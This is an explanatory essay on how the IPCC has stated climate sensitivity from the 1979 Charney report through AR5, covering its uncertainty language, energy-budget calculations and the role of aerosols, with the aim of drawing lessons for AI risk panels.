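# When the IPCC withheld a best estimate of climate sensitivity, and what this teaches AI risk panels

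## What climate sensitivity is and how the IPCC states uncertainty

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface warms when the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the atmosphere doubles. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published the first estimate in 1896. Sensitivity matters because climate models project quite different temperatures for the same emissions, and much of the difference comes from their different sensitivities.

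The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate sensitivity every few years from published research. It gave a range but no central value in its Fifth Assessment Report (AR5, 2013), then gave a central value again, 3°C, in its Sixth (AR6, 2021). Panels that assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar decision, since their experts' estimates also conflict. Whether the climate case can guide them depends on what kind of quantity climate sensitivity is and what the IPCC means by words like "likely".

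### Two measures of warming

Climate scientists use two versions of climate sensitivity. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), the AR6 chapter on the subject, defines equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) as the rise in global surface temperature after CO2 has doubled from its pre-industrial level, stayed there, and the climate has settled. The climate has settled when the energy entering and leaving the planet balances on average over several centuries. The definition leaves out the slow response of the ice sheets, which may need millennia, and any effect of warming on the CO2 concentration, which it fixes in advance.

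The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming reached when CO2, rising by 1% a year, has doubled after 70 years. TCR is always smaller than ECS because the ocean is still absorbing heat at that point, which keeps the surface cooler. The gap between the two widens as sensitivity rises, so a very high ECS does not imply an equally extreme TCR. This makes TCR easier to estimate from observations than ECS.

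Both quantities are idealised. CO2 will never double at a set rate and then stay constant for a thousand years, so scientists have to infer ECS from other evidence.

### Why the upper end stretches

Forcing is the size of a disturbance to the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). A positive forcing means more energy comes in than goes out. The surface then warms, and a warmer planet radiates more energy to space, which gradually closes the gap. Warming also causes other changes that help close the gap or slow its closing. Melting Arctic sea ice, for example, slows it by exposing darker water, which absorbs more sunlight.

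The feedback parameter, λ, sums up all these responses: it is the change in the planet's net energy intake for each degree of warming. (The literature has no standard symbol or sign for it, and Forster and colleagues write α.) For a stable climate λ is negative, and the more negative it is, the less warming the planet needs to restore the balance. In symbols,

ΔN = ΔF + λΔT

where ΔN is the change in net energy intake, ΔF the forcing and ΔT the warming. At the new equilibrium ΔN is zero. Writing F for the forcing from doubled CO2 and rearranging gives

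ECS = F / (−λ)

Forster and colleagues put F at 3.93 W/m². If the feedback parameter λ is −1.3 W/m² per degree, ECS is 3.93 / 1.3, or about 3.0°C. If λ is −0.8, ECS rises to about 4.9°C, and if λ is −1.8, it falls to about 2.2°C. An error of 0.5 in λ can therefore raise ECS by 1.9°C but lower it by only 0.8°C. Because the formula divides by λ, this asymmetry grows as λ approaches zero.

Because of this asymmetry, scientists' uncertainty can be symmetrical about feedbacks and still be lopsided about sensitivity. When Forster and colleagues estimated λ from the physics of individual processes, they gave it a bell-shaped distribution around −1.16. The resulting distribution for ECS had a median of 3.4°C and a central 90% range of 2.1°C to 7.7°C, which extended more than three times as far above the median as below it. Uncertainty about λ contributed roughly three times as much to the width of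 that range as uncertainty about F did. This skew is one reason why the top of the range has been so much harder to settle than the bottom, and why the midpoint of the range is a poor substitute for a central value.

### Where the estimates come from

A line of evidence is a way of estimating ECS that rests on its own data and assumptions. The assessments have drawn on five.

- **Physical processes.** Scientists estimate each feedback separately, from theory, observation and detailed simulation, and add them up. Clouds contribute the largest uncertainty, because they can both reflect sunlight and trap heat.
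- **The instrumental record.** Thermometer records since about 1850, together with estimates of the forcing and of the heat the planet is taking up, yield what scientists call an energy-budget estimate of ECS. Cooling by aerosol particles has hidden part of the warming from greenhouse gases, and nobody knows exactly how much.
- **Past climates.** At the coldest point of the last ice age, around 20,000 years ago, the world was some 5 to 7°C colder than before industrialisation, and the climate had had time to come close to equilibrium. Researchers must reconstruct the temperatures from indirect traces, such as the chemistry of sediments, and for periods older than the ice cores they must reconstruct the CO2 as well.
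- **Climate models.** Researchers abruptly double or quadruple the CO2 in a simulation, follow the energy imbalance as it shrinks with warming, and extrapolate to the temperature at which it would vanish.
- **Emergent constraints.** Across a set of models, researchers look for a statistical relation between ECS and something observable, such as the warming since the 1970s. The real-world observation then indicates which values of ECS are more credible.

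This list is a matter of judgement. Allan, Arias and colleagues count only four lines of evidence in *Frequently Asked Questions*, the plain-language companion to AR6, because the IPCC no longer treats the models' own sensitivities as a separate line. They add that the remaining four all still rely on climate models to some extent. The lines are therefore less independent than their number suggests, and agreement among them is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

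### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC issues guidance on how to express uncertainty so that its hundreds of authors use the same words in the same sense. The version for AR5, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), sets out two scales.

The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
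|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may add a few finer terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95% or more. The categories overlap, so anything very likely is also likely. When the IPCC calls a range for ECS likely, it means the true value has at least about a two-in-three chance of being inside the range. Up to a third of the probability may be outside, and readers can't tell from the word alone how much of that is above the range and how much is below. This matters a lot for ECS because its probability distribution has a long upper tail.

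Confidence is a judgement about how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high), then combine these into one of five grades from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow different grades for the same pair of ratings, as long as confidence increases with evidence and agreement. They also warn against reading confidence as a probability. A team can, for example, have high confidence that an outcome has only a 10% chance of happening.

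Authors should attach a likelihood to an outcome only if their confidence is high or very high, and they then need not state that confidence. When an IPCC report says "likely" without a confidence level, it therefore also implies that the evidence is strong. AR6 kept both scales but brought them closer together. *Technical Summary*, by Arias, Bellouin and colleagues, describes likelihood as a quantified measure of confidence, which doesn't quite fit the earlier warning.

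### When the evidence supports a range and no more

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask IPCC authors to report as much about a quantity as the evidence supports, on a scale that runs from weak evidence to strong. If the processes behind a quantity are poorly known, authors should describe the evidence and the level of agreement without assigning confidence. If they know only the sign or order of magnitude of a change, they should give that, with a level of confidence where possible. With better evidence they can give a range, then a probability for an event or a range of outcomes, and with the best evidence a full probability distribution.

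Under the instructions, authors who can give a range should attach a likelihood or probability to it if possible, and otherwise only a level of confidence. They should explain what determines the outer bounds, state their assumptions, and estimate how much the result depends on the structure of the models used. Where appropriate, they should also report the probability of values outside the range.

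None of these instructions mentions a best estimate, so authors may give a likely range with or without a central value. But authors who omit the central value still need to explain why, because the guidance asks them in general to convey the most information and obliges them to publish a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind each key finding.

In AR6, Forster and colleagues withheld a best estimate of ECS for a single line of evidence, the instrumental record. They derived firm lower bounds from it, but a best estimate would have depended too strongly on assumptions about how feedbacks will change as the world warms.

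Mastrandrea and colleagues give two further pieces of advice that are relevant to central values. They caution that groups tend to converge on a view and grow overconfident in it, and that experts anchor on the numbers in earlier reports, so they suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion begins. They also encourage authors to describe the tails of a distribution, since risk depends on consequences as well as probability, and an improbable outcome may matter most. The guidance was supporting material, which does not go through formal IPCC review, although the Panel urged authors to implement it.

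### A range, a best estimate and a distribution

An invented example shows how these three statements differ. A town asks a panel of engineers how long its old water main will last. The engineers use two methods, one based on corrosion readings from the pipe and the other on records of bursts in similar pipes elsewhere. The methods give the following probabilities.

| Years until the main fails | Corrosion readings | Burst records |
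|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 8% | 1% |
| 5 to 10 | 17% | 4% |
| 10 to 20 | 45% | 15% |
| 20 to 40 | 25% | 60% |
| Over 40 | 5% | 20% |

The corrosion readings give a 70% chance that the main will fail between 10 and 40 years from now, and the burst records give a 75% chance. Whichever method is right, the panel can say that the main will likely last 10 to 40 years.

The panel cannot name a best estimate as easily as a likely range. The median is about 16 years based on the corrosion readings and 30 based on the burst records, and the middle of the range, 25 years, matches neither. The panel could average the two methods, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give each, which it did not have to do for the likely range.

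A panel has to agree on more to publish a full distribution than to publish a best estimate. Suppose both methods had put the median at 20 years. The panel could have printed 20 as its best estimate and still been unable to agree whether the chance of a burst within five years was 8% or 1%. A town deciding whether to buy emergency pumps would need that probability more than the median.

Readers can work out both a range and a central value from a full probability distribution, though in a lopsided distribution the mean, median and most probable value differ, so someone has to choose which to use. Given only a range or only a central value, they can't work out the other. A panel that publishes only a likely range therefore makes a weaker claim than one that adds a best estimate, and readers can't supply the missing estimate by taking the midpoint.

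### Who writes and who approves

Scientists write the chapters, and an elected bureau for each working group selects the coordinating lead authors and lead authors under the procedures of the IPCC (2013). Working Group I covers the physical science. Each bureau chooses from experts nominated by governments and observer organisations and others known for their publications, and it must aim for a range of scientific views and regions. The selected authors may enlist other contributors. Experts review the first draft, governments and experts review the second, and review editors oversee the handling of comments. The lead authors remain responsible for the content of their chapters. The procedures also require them to identify differing views that have significant scientific support and to set out the arguments for each.

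The Summary for Policymakers, the short text at the front of the report, goes through a different process. The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting it. Governments comment in writing, and then their delegates meet the authors in a plenary session and go through the text line by line until they agree. The IPCC reserves the word "approval" for this process. The full report receives only "acceptance", which involves no line-by-line discussion. The factsheet *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (IPCC, 2024) defines acceptance as signifying that the report presents a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. Once a working group has approved its summary, the Panel as a whole cannot change it.

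The session matters because the summary is the part most people see. *The Politics of Approval* describes how the summary's sentences and figures are used in ministers' speeches, press coverage and international negotiations. Governments therefore have a strong interest in the wording and real influence over it.

The authors attend to keep the summary consistent with the chapters, so governments could hardly insert a best estimate of ECS that the chapters did not support. But the procedures do not oblige governments to print every number in the chapters. After a chapter is accepted, its authors may change it only to correct minor errors or to match the approved summary, and they must list those changes in writing. Anyone who wants to know why a summary lacks a best estimate also has to check whether the chapters gave one.

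## From 1979 to 2007: a stable range and a changing central value

The IPCC first omitted a best estimate of ECS in its Third Assessment Report (2001), although some commentators claimed in 2014 that AR5 was the first report without one. The 2001 report gave only a range, 1.5 to 4.5°C. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) had given the same range, with a central value near 3°C. The IPCC repeated the range in its first three reports, but it lowered the central value to 2.5°C in 1990 and dropped it in 2001. The Fourth Assessment Report (AR4, 2007) raised the lower bound to 2°C and gave a best estimate of about 3°C.

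| Assessment | Range | Central value | Probability attached to the range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | Near 3°C | "Probable error", meaning unclear | Five simulations from two research groups |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None | Climate models and observed warming |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None | Mostly climate models |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | None | "Likely", in the everyday sense | Mostly climate models |
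| IPCC, 2007 (AR4) | 2–4.5°C | About 3°C | Likely (at least 66%) | Observed warming, eruptions, past climates and climate models |

### The Charney report

In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust existing studies of CO2 and warming. The academy convened nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney, and they met for five days that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts.

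The group relied mainly on five simulations. Syukuro Manabe's team at a US government laboratory in Princeton had run three of them, which gave warmings of about 3, 3 and 2°C for doubled CO2. James Hansen's team at NASA had run the other two, which gave 3.5 and 3.9°C. Only one of the five had been published.

Charney's group looked at how each model handled tropical storm clouds, snow and ice, and judged that Hansen's models probably exaggerated the feedbacks that add to warming while Manabe's understated them. It therefore took 2°C from Manabe's models as a lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's two, as an upper bound. The group called these bounds "at best informed guesses" and widened them to allow for error. It lowered the bottom by only 0.5°C, because it had found no evidence of a strong feedback that would reduce the warming, and raised the top by 1°C, because the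 effect of high clouds was so uncertain. The resulting range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C.

The group also made a simpler estimate from the physics of individual feedbacks. It put the forcing from doubled CO2 at about 4 W/m² and the feedback parameter at −1.7 ± 0.8 W/m² per degree. Dividing the forcing by the magnitude of the feedback parameter gives a range of roughly 1.6 to 4.5°C and a central value of 2.4°C. The two methods gave nearly the same range, but their central values differed by about 0.6°C.

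It is hard to tell how likely the group thought the true value was to fall within its range. The summary gives 3°C "with a probable error of ±1.5°C", and in statistics a probable error is traditionally a margin with only a 50% chance of containing the true value. Later in the report, however, the group simply says it believes the warming will be in the range.

### 1990 to 2001: the central value falls, then disappears

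The academy's 1983 report, *Changing Climate*, kept the range but favoured its lower half, according to *Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (2010), a blog post by the son of the report's chairman. It did so because of the temperature record, combined with assumptions about past CO2. Some readers of the post disputed his interpretation, but the IPCC reasoned similarly in 1990.

For its first report, in 1990, the IPCC had model results from 1.9 to 5.2°C, most of them close to 4°C. Newer simulations with more detailed clouds gave lower values, and the warming of the past century also pointed to the lower half of the range. The IPCC left the range at 1.5 to 4.5°C and chose 2.5°C as its best estimate. It gave a single value partly for practical reasons, noting that scientists were reluctant to single one out but that it needed one to present projections.

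The best estimate did help readers. The IPCC published its 1990 projections in low, middle and high versions and labelled the middle one "best". Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts common arguments against climate science, later criticised the Wall Street Journal for using only the high version.

In 1995 the IPCC kept both the range and its best estimate of 2.5°C, which was 1.3°C below the 3.8°C average of the 17 models it drew on. By 2001 the average had fallen to 3.5°C, across 15 models, and the IPCC no longer named a central value. To project temperatures without one, it tuned a simple climate model to each of seven complex models, whose sensitivities ranged from 1.7 to 4.2°C, and reported the spread of the results.

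The 2001 report's technical summary called the range "likely". The report elsewhere defined that word as a 66–90% chance, so a careful reader could easily have assumed that the definition applied. But nobody had calculated a probability for the range, and the IPCC explained in a 2007 footnote that it had used the word only in a general sense.

In the technical summary of AR4, the IPCC (2007) claimed that a best estimate had not been possible before. This is right about the 2001 report but wrong about the 1990 and 1995 reports, unless one treats their 2.5°C as only a working assumption for projections.

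### How AR4 arrived at 3°C

Three reports in a row with the same range had become an embarrassment. At a July 2004 workshop in Paris to prepare for AR4, the IPCC (2004) described sensitivity as still "uncertain by a factor of three". But by then researchers had begun to publish probability distributions for ECS, and the IPCC had several kinds of evidence to compare.

- **Observed warming.** Most energy-budget and similar studies found a sensitivity below 1.5°C very unlikely. In a passage that Skeptical Science quotes, the AR4 chapter on observations put the most likely value between 2 and 3°C.
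- **Volcanic eruptions.** Particles from a large eruption cool the surface for a few years. Models with a sensitivity of around 3°C reproduced the observed cooling best, but the method could not exclude values above 4.5°C.
- **The last ice age.** Two studies used reconstructed tropical sea temperatures. Their results differed substantially from each other, though both overlapped with the other evidence.
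- **Many versions of one model.** Researchers changed a model's settings for poorly known processes, then checked each version against today's climate. Three such studies together pointed to about 3.2°C and made values below about 2°C very unlikely.
- **The main climate models.** The average of 18 models was 3.3°C. A bell curve fitted to their results gave a central 90% range of 2.1 to 4.4°C, although nobody had designed this collection of models to sample the uncertainty, and the fit treats each as equally credible.

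The IPCC acknowledged that it had no established formal method for merging these results into one distribution, because the studies rested on different assumptions. It therefore weighed them by judgement. Most of the studies ignored errors in the basic structure of their models, so their ranges were probably too narrow. On the other hand, several largely independent methods gave similar answers, which should constrain sensitivity better than any one of them could. The IPCC settled on a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, a most likely value of about 3°C, and a very likely lower bound of 1.5°C. (AR5 moved the bottom of the likely range back to 1.5°C in 2013.)

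Observed warming implied a somewhat lower sensitivity than the models did, as it had in 1990. The value of 3°C was at the top of the observational values and slightly below the model averages. But the difference was small enough for one number to summarize both fairly, even without an agreed distribution.

In its technical summary, the IPCC used the best estimate to work out the eventual warming if the world stabilised greenhouse gases at different levels. At the equivalent of 450 parts per million of CO2, the best estimate of warming was 2.1°C, with a likely range of 1.4 to 3.1°C. At 550 parts per million, almost double the pre-industrial level, it was 2.9°C, with a likely range of 1.9 to 4.4°C. The IPCC got these figures by multiplying the sensitivity by the number of CO2 doublings, so without a best estimate of ECS it could have given only the ranges.

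### Why AR4 left the upper end open

AR4 contains no "very likely" upper bound. The IPCC wrote that the evidence did not rule out a sensitivity of 6°C or more, though values well above 4.5°C fitted the observations less well.

One obstacle was the cooling effect of aerosols. In an example with invented numbers, the surface has warmed by 0.8°C and the planet is taking in 0.6 W/m² more energy than it loses. If the forcing so far is 1.8 W/m², the equation ΔN = ΔF + λΔT gives a feedback parameter of −1.5, and ECS is about 2.6°C. If aerosols have cancelled more of the greenhouse effect, so that the forcing is a third lower at 1.2 W/m², the feedback parameter is −0.75 and ECS doubles to about 5.2°C. Poor measurements of ocean heat uptake added to the problem.

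Better measurements would have helped, but the more basic difficulty was that as sensitivity rises, each further increase has less effect on most of what scientists can observe. A planet with an ECS of 6°C and one with an ECS of 8°C may look much alike after a century of warming, because the extra warming takes so long to appear. Researchers who tested many versions of a single model had the same difficulty and could reject only some of the very sensitive versions for matching observations poorly.

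Many of the studies began with a prior, a distribution that assigns probabilities to possible sensitivities before the data are considered. The IPCC (2007) warned that the choice of prior, including the range of values a study considers, also affects the results. The prior matters more where the data provide little constraint, as they do for high sensitivities.

The IPCC therefore gave no probability for a sensitivity above 4.5°C. But even the short IPCC (2007) Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of all the working groups, gives the best estimate together with the warning that the IPCC could not exclude such values.

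### Why the range barely moved

In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), Jeroen van der Sluijs and three colleagues studied how the range had persisted. They compared the assessments published since 1979 and drew on interviews with climate scientists. Climate models had changed enormously over that time, but the assessments kept the same upper and lower bounds. The researchers concluded that scientists had kept the range stable by reinterpreting it. One modeller told them that the IPCC had wanted to attach probability limits to the range, and that modellers had refused because the spread of their results was nothing like an experimental error.

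Van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range an "anchoring device". They meant partly that people stick to a familiar number, but also that the fixed range helped modellers, other scientists and policymakers work together, since each group could use it without agreeing on exactly what it meant. According to Lahn's *Boundary Objects*, modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models with one another, and assessment reports then presented it as a measure of how much the real climate would warm. In 1995 Bert Bolin, a former member of Charney's group who now chaired the IPCC, included the range among his main messages to governments at the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention. Lahn notes that this use in policy created a demand for scientists to determine sensitivity as a property of the climate.

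The assessments offer some support for this account. In 1979 the range came from a handful of simulations plus margins added by judgement. In 1990 some models gave values above the upper bound of 4.5°C, but the IPCC left the range unchanged and took account of new evidence by changing the central value.

A more charitable explanation is that the range stayed wide because the uncertainty remained large. Wigley and colleagues found in 1997 that observed warming could not constrain ECS more tightly than 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC (2007) reported that later studies had confirmed this, particularly for the upper end. The spread between models had also changed little despite years of development. Clouds, the reason for Charney's extra margin, were still the main source of that spread. A retrospective, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: Perspectives on a Scientific Assessment*, judged many of the Charney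 report's findings still valid after 30 more years of research.

The two explanations are compatible. Persistent uncertainty explains why the range stayed wide, but not why its endpoints stayed at exactly 1.5 and 4.5°C through three IPCC reports with different sets of models. The assessors probably deferred somewhat to the earlier numbers, a tendency Mastrandrea and colleagues later warned IPCC authors about. In AR4, the assessors raised the lower bound once several methods supported a higher one, which is some evidence that they were willing to depart from the old range. That evidence is limited because the researchers behind those methods also knew the old range when they chose their assumptions.

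Anchoring can affect the people who use an assessment as well as those who write it. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill et al., 2007), published the same year as AR4, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, which numerical estimates then fixed in policymakers' minds. It argued that governments now needed consensus less than they needed a full account of the uncertainty, including extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out or play down.

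## The evidence that disagreed in 2013

When the IPCC wrote AR4, observed warming implied a slightly lower sensitivity than the climate models did, and 3°C was close enough to both to serve as a best estimate. By AR5 the difference had grown. An energy-budget estimate for the 2000s gave about 2.0°C, while the newest climate models averaged 3.2°C. Some studies of past climates supported lower values and others supported higher ones.

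The IPCC assessed this evidence in three 2013 chapters of AR5. *Evaluation of Climate Models* (chapter 9) covers the models, and *Detection and Attribution of Climate Change* (chapter 10) covers observed warming and past climates. The IPCC weighs all the evidence together in chapter 12.

### Climate models and today's climate

For AR5, modelling groups around the world ran a common set of experiments, the fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP5). Their models' sensitivities ranged from 2.1 to 4.7°C. The average of 3.2°C was close to that of the previous generation, and the spread had hardly narrowed. Clouds were still the main cause of the spread, according to AR5 text reproduced by the website GreenFacts.

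The average of a group of models may not be a good estimate of the real value, because some of the models are similar in structure and share the same biases. The group therefore provides fewer independent estimates than it has models.

Researchers also checked models against observed climatology, the average state of today's climate and its variability. As they had for AR4, they compared many versions of the same model. The versions with a sensitivity of 3 to 4°C had the smallest errors for many of the quantities tested. This result favoured the upper part of the range and was the strongest argument in 2013 that the model average was not too high.

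This argument was still fairly weak. A model can reproduce today's climate well but respond wrongly to more CO2, particularly if it simulates clouds badly. Chapter 9 describes a test in which Räisänen and colleagues weighted the previous generation of models by how well each simulated the present climate. The weighting reduced the errors in simulated 21st-century warming by only 10 to 20%. Many other studies looked for strong links between models' present-day performance and future warming but found none. The climatology results also came from climate models, so they were not an independent check on the model average.

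### Calculating sensitivity from the energy budget

An energy-budget estimate uses the equation from the first section, ΔN = ΔF + λΔT. Rearranging it gives the feedback parameter, λ = (ΔN − ΔF) / ΔT, and substituting that into ECS = F / (−λ) gives

ECS = F × ΔT / (ΔF − ΔN)

ΔF − ΔN is the part of the forcing that the planet has already balanced by warming. The formula scales up the warming this part has produced to match the forcing from doubled CO2.

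The best-known calculation of this kind in AR5 came from Otto, Otto and colleagues (2013), in *Energy budget constraints on climate response*. Its 17 authors included Reto Knutti, who also worked on AR5's chapter 12, and Nicholas Lewis, a critic of the IPCC's estimates. They compared the 2000s with 1860–1879 and used these inputs, with 5–95% uncertainties:

- **Warming (ΔT):** 0.75 ± 0.20°C, from thermometer records.
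- **Change in forcing (ΔF):** 1.95 ± 0.58 W/m², mostly from climate models, with an adjustment for aerosols.
- **Change in heat uptake (ΔN):** 0.65 ± 0.27 W/m², mostly from measurements of ocean temperature.
- **Forcing from doubled CO2 (F):** 3.44 W/m² ± 10%, also from climate models.

Multiplying F by ΔT gives 3.44 × 0.75 = 2.58. Subtracting heat uptake from forcing gives 1.95 − 0.65 = 1.30. Dividing 2.58 by 1.30 gives an ECS of 1.98, or about 2.0°C. The corresponding feedback parameter is −1.73 W/m² per degree. With the same F, an ECS of 3.2°C would need a feedback parameter of about −1.08.

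Otto and colleagues reported an energy-budget estimate of 2.0°C, with a 5–95% interval of 1.2 to 3.9°C. The interval extends more than twice as far above the estimate as below it. It includes the CMIP5 average of 3.2°C, but the estimate itself is just below the lowest sensitivity among the CMIP5 models.

Otto and colleagues also tested how far the answer depended on their choices.

| Change to the calculation | ECS (°C) | 5–95% interval (°C) |
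|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.2–3.9 |
| Twice as much heat uptake in 1860–1879 | 1.9 | 1.2–3.5 |
| A different record of upper-ocean heat | 1.8 | 1.1–3.3 |
| A forcing of 3.7 W/m² for doubled CO2 | 2.2 | 1.4–4.0 |
| No adjustment for aerosols | 2.4 | 1.4–5.7 |

The aerosol adjustment mattered most. In ten recent models, aerosols had an average forcing of −1.17 W/m², which was 0.2 to 0.4 W/m² stronger than the latest estimates based on satellite data. Otto and colleagues therefore added 0.3 W/m² to the total forcing for 2010 and scaled earlier years to match. Without this step, their results would have agreed with AR4's range. They acknowledged that the satellite data also had biases and constrained the forcing only weakly.

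### How far aerosols move the answer

AR5 put the forcing from aerosols at −0.9 W/m², with a range from −1.9 to −0.1. Otto and colleagues' adjusted figure of about −0.9 (−1.17 + 0.3) was close to the middle of that range. The next table repeats their calculation, changing only the aerosol forcing. The table is approximate because AR5 measures the forcing from 1750, while Otto and colleagues measured it from 1860–1879.

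| Aerosol forcing (W/m²) | ΔF (W/m²) | ΔF − ΔN (W/m²) | ECS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.75 | 2.10 | 1.2 |
| −0.5 | 2.35 | 1.70 | 1.5 |
| −0.9 | 1.95 | 1.30 | 2.0 |
| −1.2 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 2.6 |
| −1.4 | 1.45 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| −1.9 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 8.6 |

In the −1.4 row, an aerosol forcing 0.5 W/m² stronger than the central value, and well inside AR5's range, is enough to raise the energy-budget estimate to the CMIP5 average. This row is more important than the 8.6°C row, where the denominator is so small that a minor error in any input would change the result greatly. Nobody proposed 8.6°C as an estimate. The observed warming and heat uptake are the same in every row, so those measurements alone could not show which row was right.

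AR5's central value for aerosols did favour low sensitivity, however. Lewis and Curry (2015), in *The implications for climate sensitivity of AR5 forcing and heat uptake estimates*, repeated the exercise with AR5's figures for forcing and heat uptake instead of forcings from climate models. They compared 1859–1882 with 1995–2011, two periods without major volcanic eruptions, and found a median ECS of 1.64°C, with a 5–95% range of 1.05 to 4.05°C and a 17–83% range of 1.25 to 2.45°C. The paper appeared too late for AR5, but it shows what the formula gives with the report's own figures.

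Lewis and Curry, too, found that aerosols contributed most to the uncertainty. A defender of the model average could therefore accept their arithmetic but expect the true aerosol forcing to be stronger than −0.9.

Other studies of recent warming used more elaborate methods, and several also found low values. Lin and colleagues, however, got 3.1°C by combining 20th-century data with a modelled estimate of the planet's present energy imbalance, although they did not try to account fully for the uncertainty. The IPCC also noted that the most probable value in such studies varied considerably with the years they covered.

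### Past climates

The climate of the last ice age was close to equilibrium, so researchers hardly need to know how much heat the ocean was absorbing. But they must count the effects of ice sheets and dust as forcings, and both have large uncertainties.

Köhler and colleagues estimated the cooling and the forcing at the coldest point of the ice age and arrived at a climate sensitivity of 2.4°C, with a 5–95% range of 1.4 to 5.2°C. Two other groups ran simplified climate models and kept the versions that matched reconstructed temperatures. Holden and colleagues, who used tropical sea temperatures, found a 90% range of 2.0 to 5.0°C. Schmittner and colleagues, who used newer data covering more of the land and ocean, found 1.4 to 2.8°C.

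The last two ranges overlap only between 2.0 and 2.8°C, even though both describe the same period. Part of the difference came from the data. In the study by Schmittner and colleagues, sea temperatures alone gave lower sensitivity estimates than land temperatures alone. The IPCC warned that errors in the model's structure and in the data could widen the study's range substantially.

The PALAEOSENS project reanalysed much older evidence, from the past 65 million years. Its 95% range, based largely on the last 800,000 years, was 1.1 to 7.0°C. Feedbacks in these climates may also have differed from today's, since a planet with large ice sheets responds somewhat differently to a forcing. Evidence from past climates was therefore useful mainly for ruling out extreme values and could not distinguish between 2.0 and 3.2°C.

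| Evidence | Central value (°C) | Range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy budget, 2000s (Otto and colleagues) | 2.0 | 1.2–3.9 |
| Energy budget, 1970–2009 (Otto and colleagues) | 1.9 | 0.9–5.0 |
| CMIP5 models | 3.2 | 2.1–4.7 |
| Observed climatology | 3–4 (smallest errors) | None given |
| Last ice age (Köhler and colleagues) | 2.4 | 1.4–5.2 |
| Last ice age (Holden and colleagues) | None given | 2.0–5.0 |
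| Last ice age (Schmittner and colleagues) | None given | 1.4–2.8 |
| Past climates (PALAEOSENS) | None given | 1.1–7.0 |

Most of these are 90% ranges, but the PALAEOSENS range is a 95% range, and the CMIP5 range is just the spread from the lowest model estimate to the highest.

### The slowdown after 1998

Much of the public argument was about the recent temperature record. From 1998 to 2012 the surface warmed at only a third to a half of its 1951–2012 rate, according to the IPCC's *Climate change 2014* (2014), the Synthesis Report of AR5. Most models had projected faster warming. The IPCC said errors in the models' solar, volcanic and aerosol forcings might have contributed to the gap, and accepted that some models might also respond too strongly to greenhouse gases.

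The slowdown barely changed the energy-budget estimate of ECS. For the 1990s, Otto and colleagues used a warming of 0.57°C, a forcing of 1.21 W/m² and a heat uptake of 0.19 W/m². This gives 3.44 × 0.57 / 1.02, or 1.9°C, almost the same as for the 2000s. Surface warming had lagged behind the growth in forcing, but measured heat uptake had risen sharply, and the formula subtracts heat uptake from forcing. The estimate of TCR, which doesn't include heat uptake, fell from 1.6°C for the 1990s to 1.3°C for the 2000s.

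So the slowdown can't explain why the central energy-budget value was near 2°C, though it did help to narrow the range. An earlier analysis with the same method could not set a finite upper limit on ECS, but the analysis of 1970–2009 data, which included the 2000s, could.

Fasullo (2014) argued in *Challenges in Constraining Climate Sensitivity* that the slowdown was poor evidence for low sensitivity. If strong negative feedbacks had caused it, the planet should have been gaining heat more slowly. Instead, the heat content of the top 2,000 metres of ocean kept rising steadily, and more of the heat was going into deeper layers. A model with an ECS of 4.1°C also reproduced the observed decadal trends fairly well.

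Fasullo tested the idea with 28 simulations from this model that differed only through natural variability. He compared the ten that warmed most at the surface in 2000–2010 with the ten that cooled most, and found no significant difference in how much heat the planet was absorbing. A decade of slow surface warming was therefore compatible with high sensitivity. This doesn't show that sensitivity was high, and a single model may exaggerate natural variability. The IPCC itself advised against giving too much weight to any short period.

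### Ocean heat, priors and compensating errors

Measurements of ocean heat also had gaps. The ocean accounted for about 94% of the heat the planet gained between 1971 and 2010, but Otto and colleagues had usable data for the water below 2,000 metres only from 1992. They had no measurements for 1860–1879 and assumed that heat uptake was small. Their tests suggest that such choices changed their central estimate of sensitivity by 0.1 or 0.2°C, so heat uptake could explain only a small part of the disagreement between estimates.

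Kuhlbrodt and Gregory found that climate models may typically move heat into the deep ocean too efficiently. A model with this fault warms too slowly at the surface, so it could match the observed record even if its sensitivity were too high. Ocean heat content in the CMIP5 models matched observations relatively well, but the IPCC cautioned that an error in the ocean and an error in the atmospheric feedbacks might be cancelling each other out.

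Aerosols allow the same kind of cancellation. Kiehl showed in 2007 that models with very different sensitivities could match the observed warming if the more sensitive ones also had stronger aerosol cooling. In CMIP5 the relation between a model's sensitivity and its forcing had largely disappeared, so there was little sign that modelling groups were adjusting aerosols to fit the record. An individual model could still match past warming because errors in its sensitivity and its aerosol cooling offset each other.

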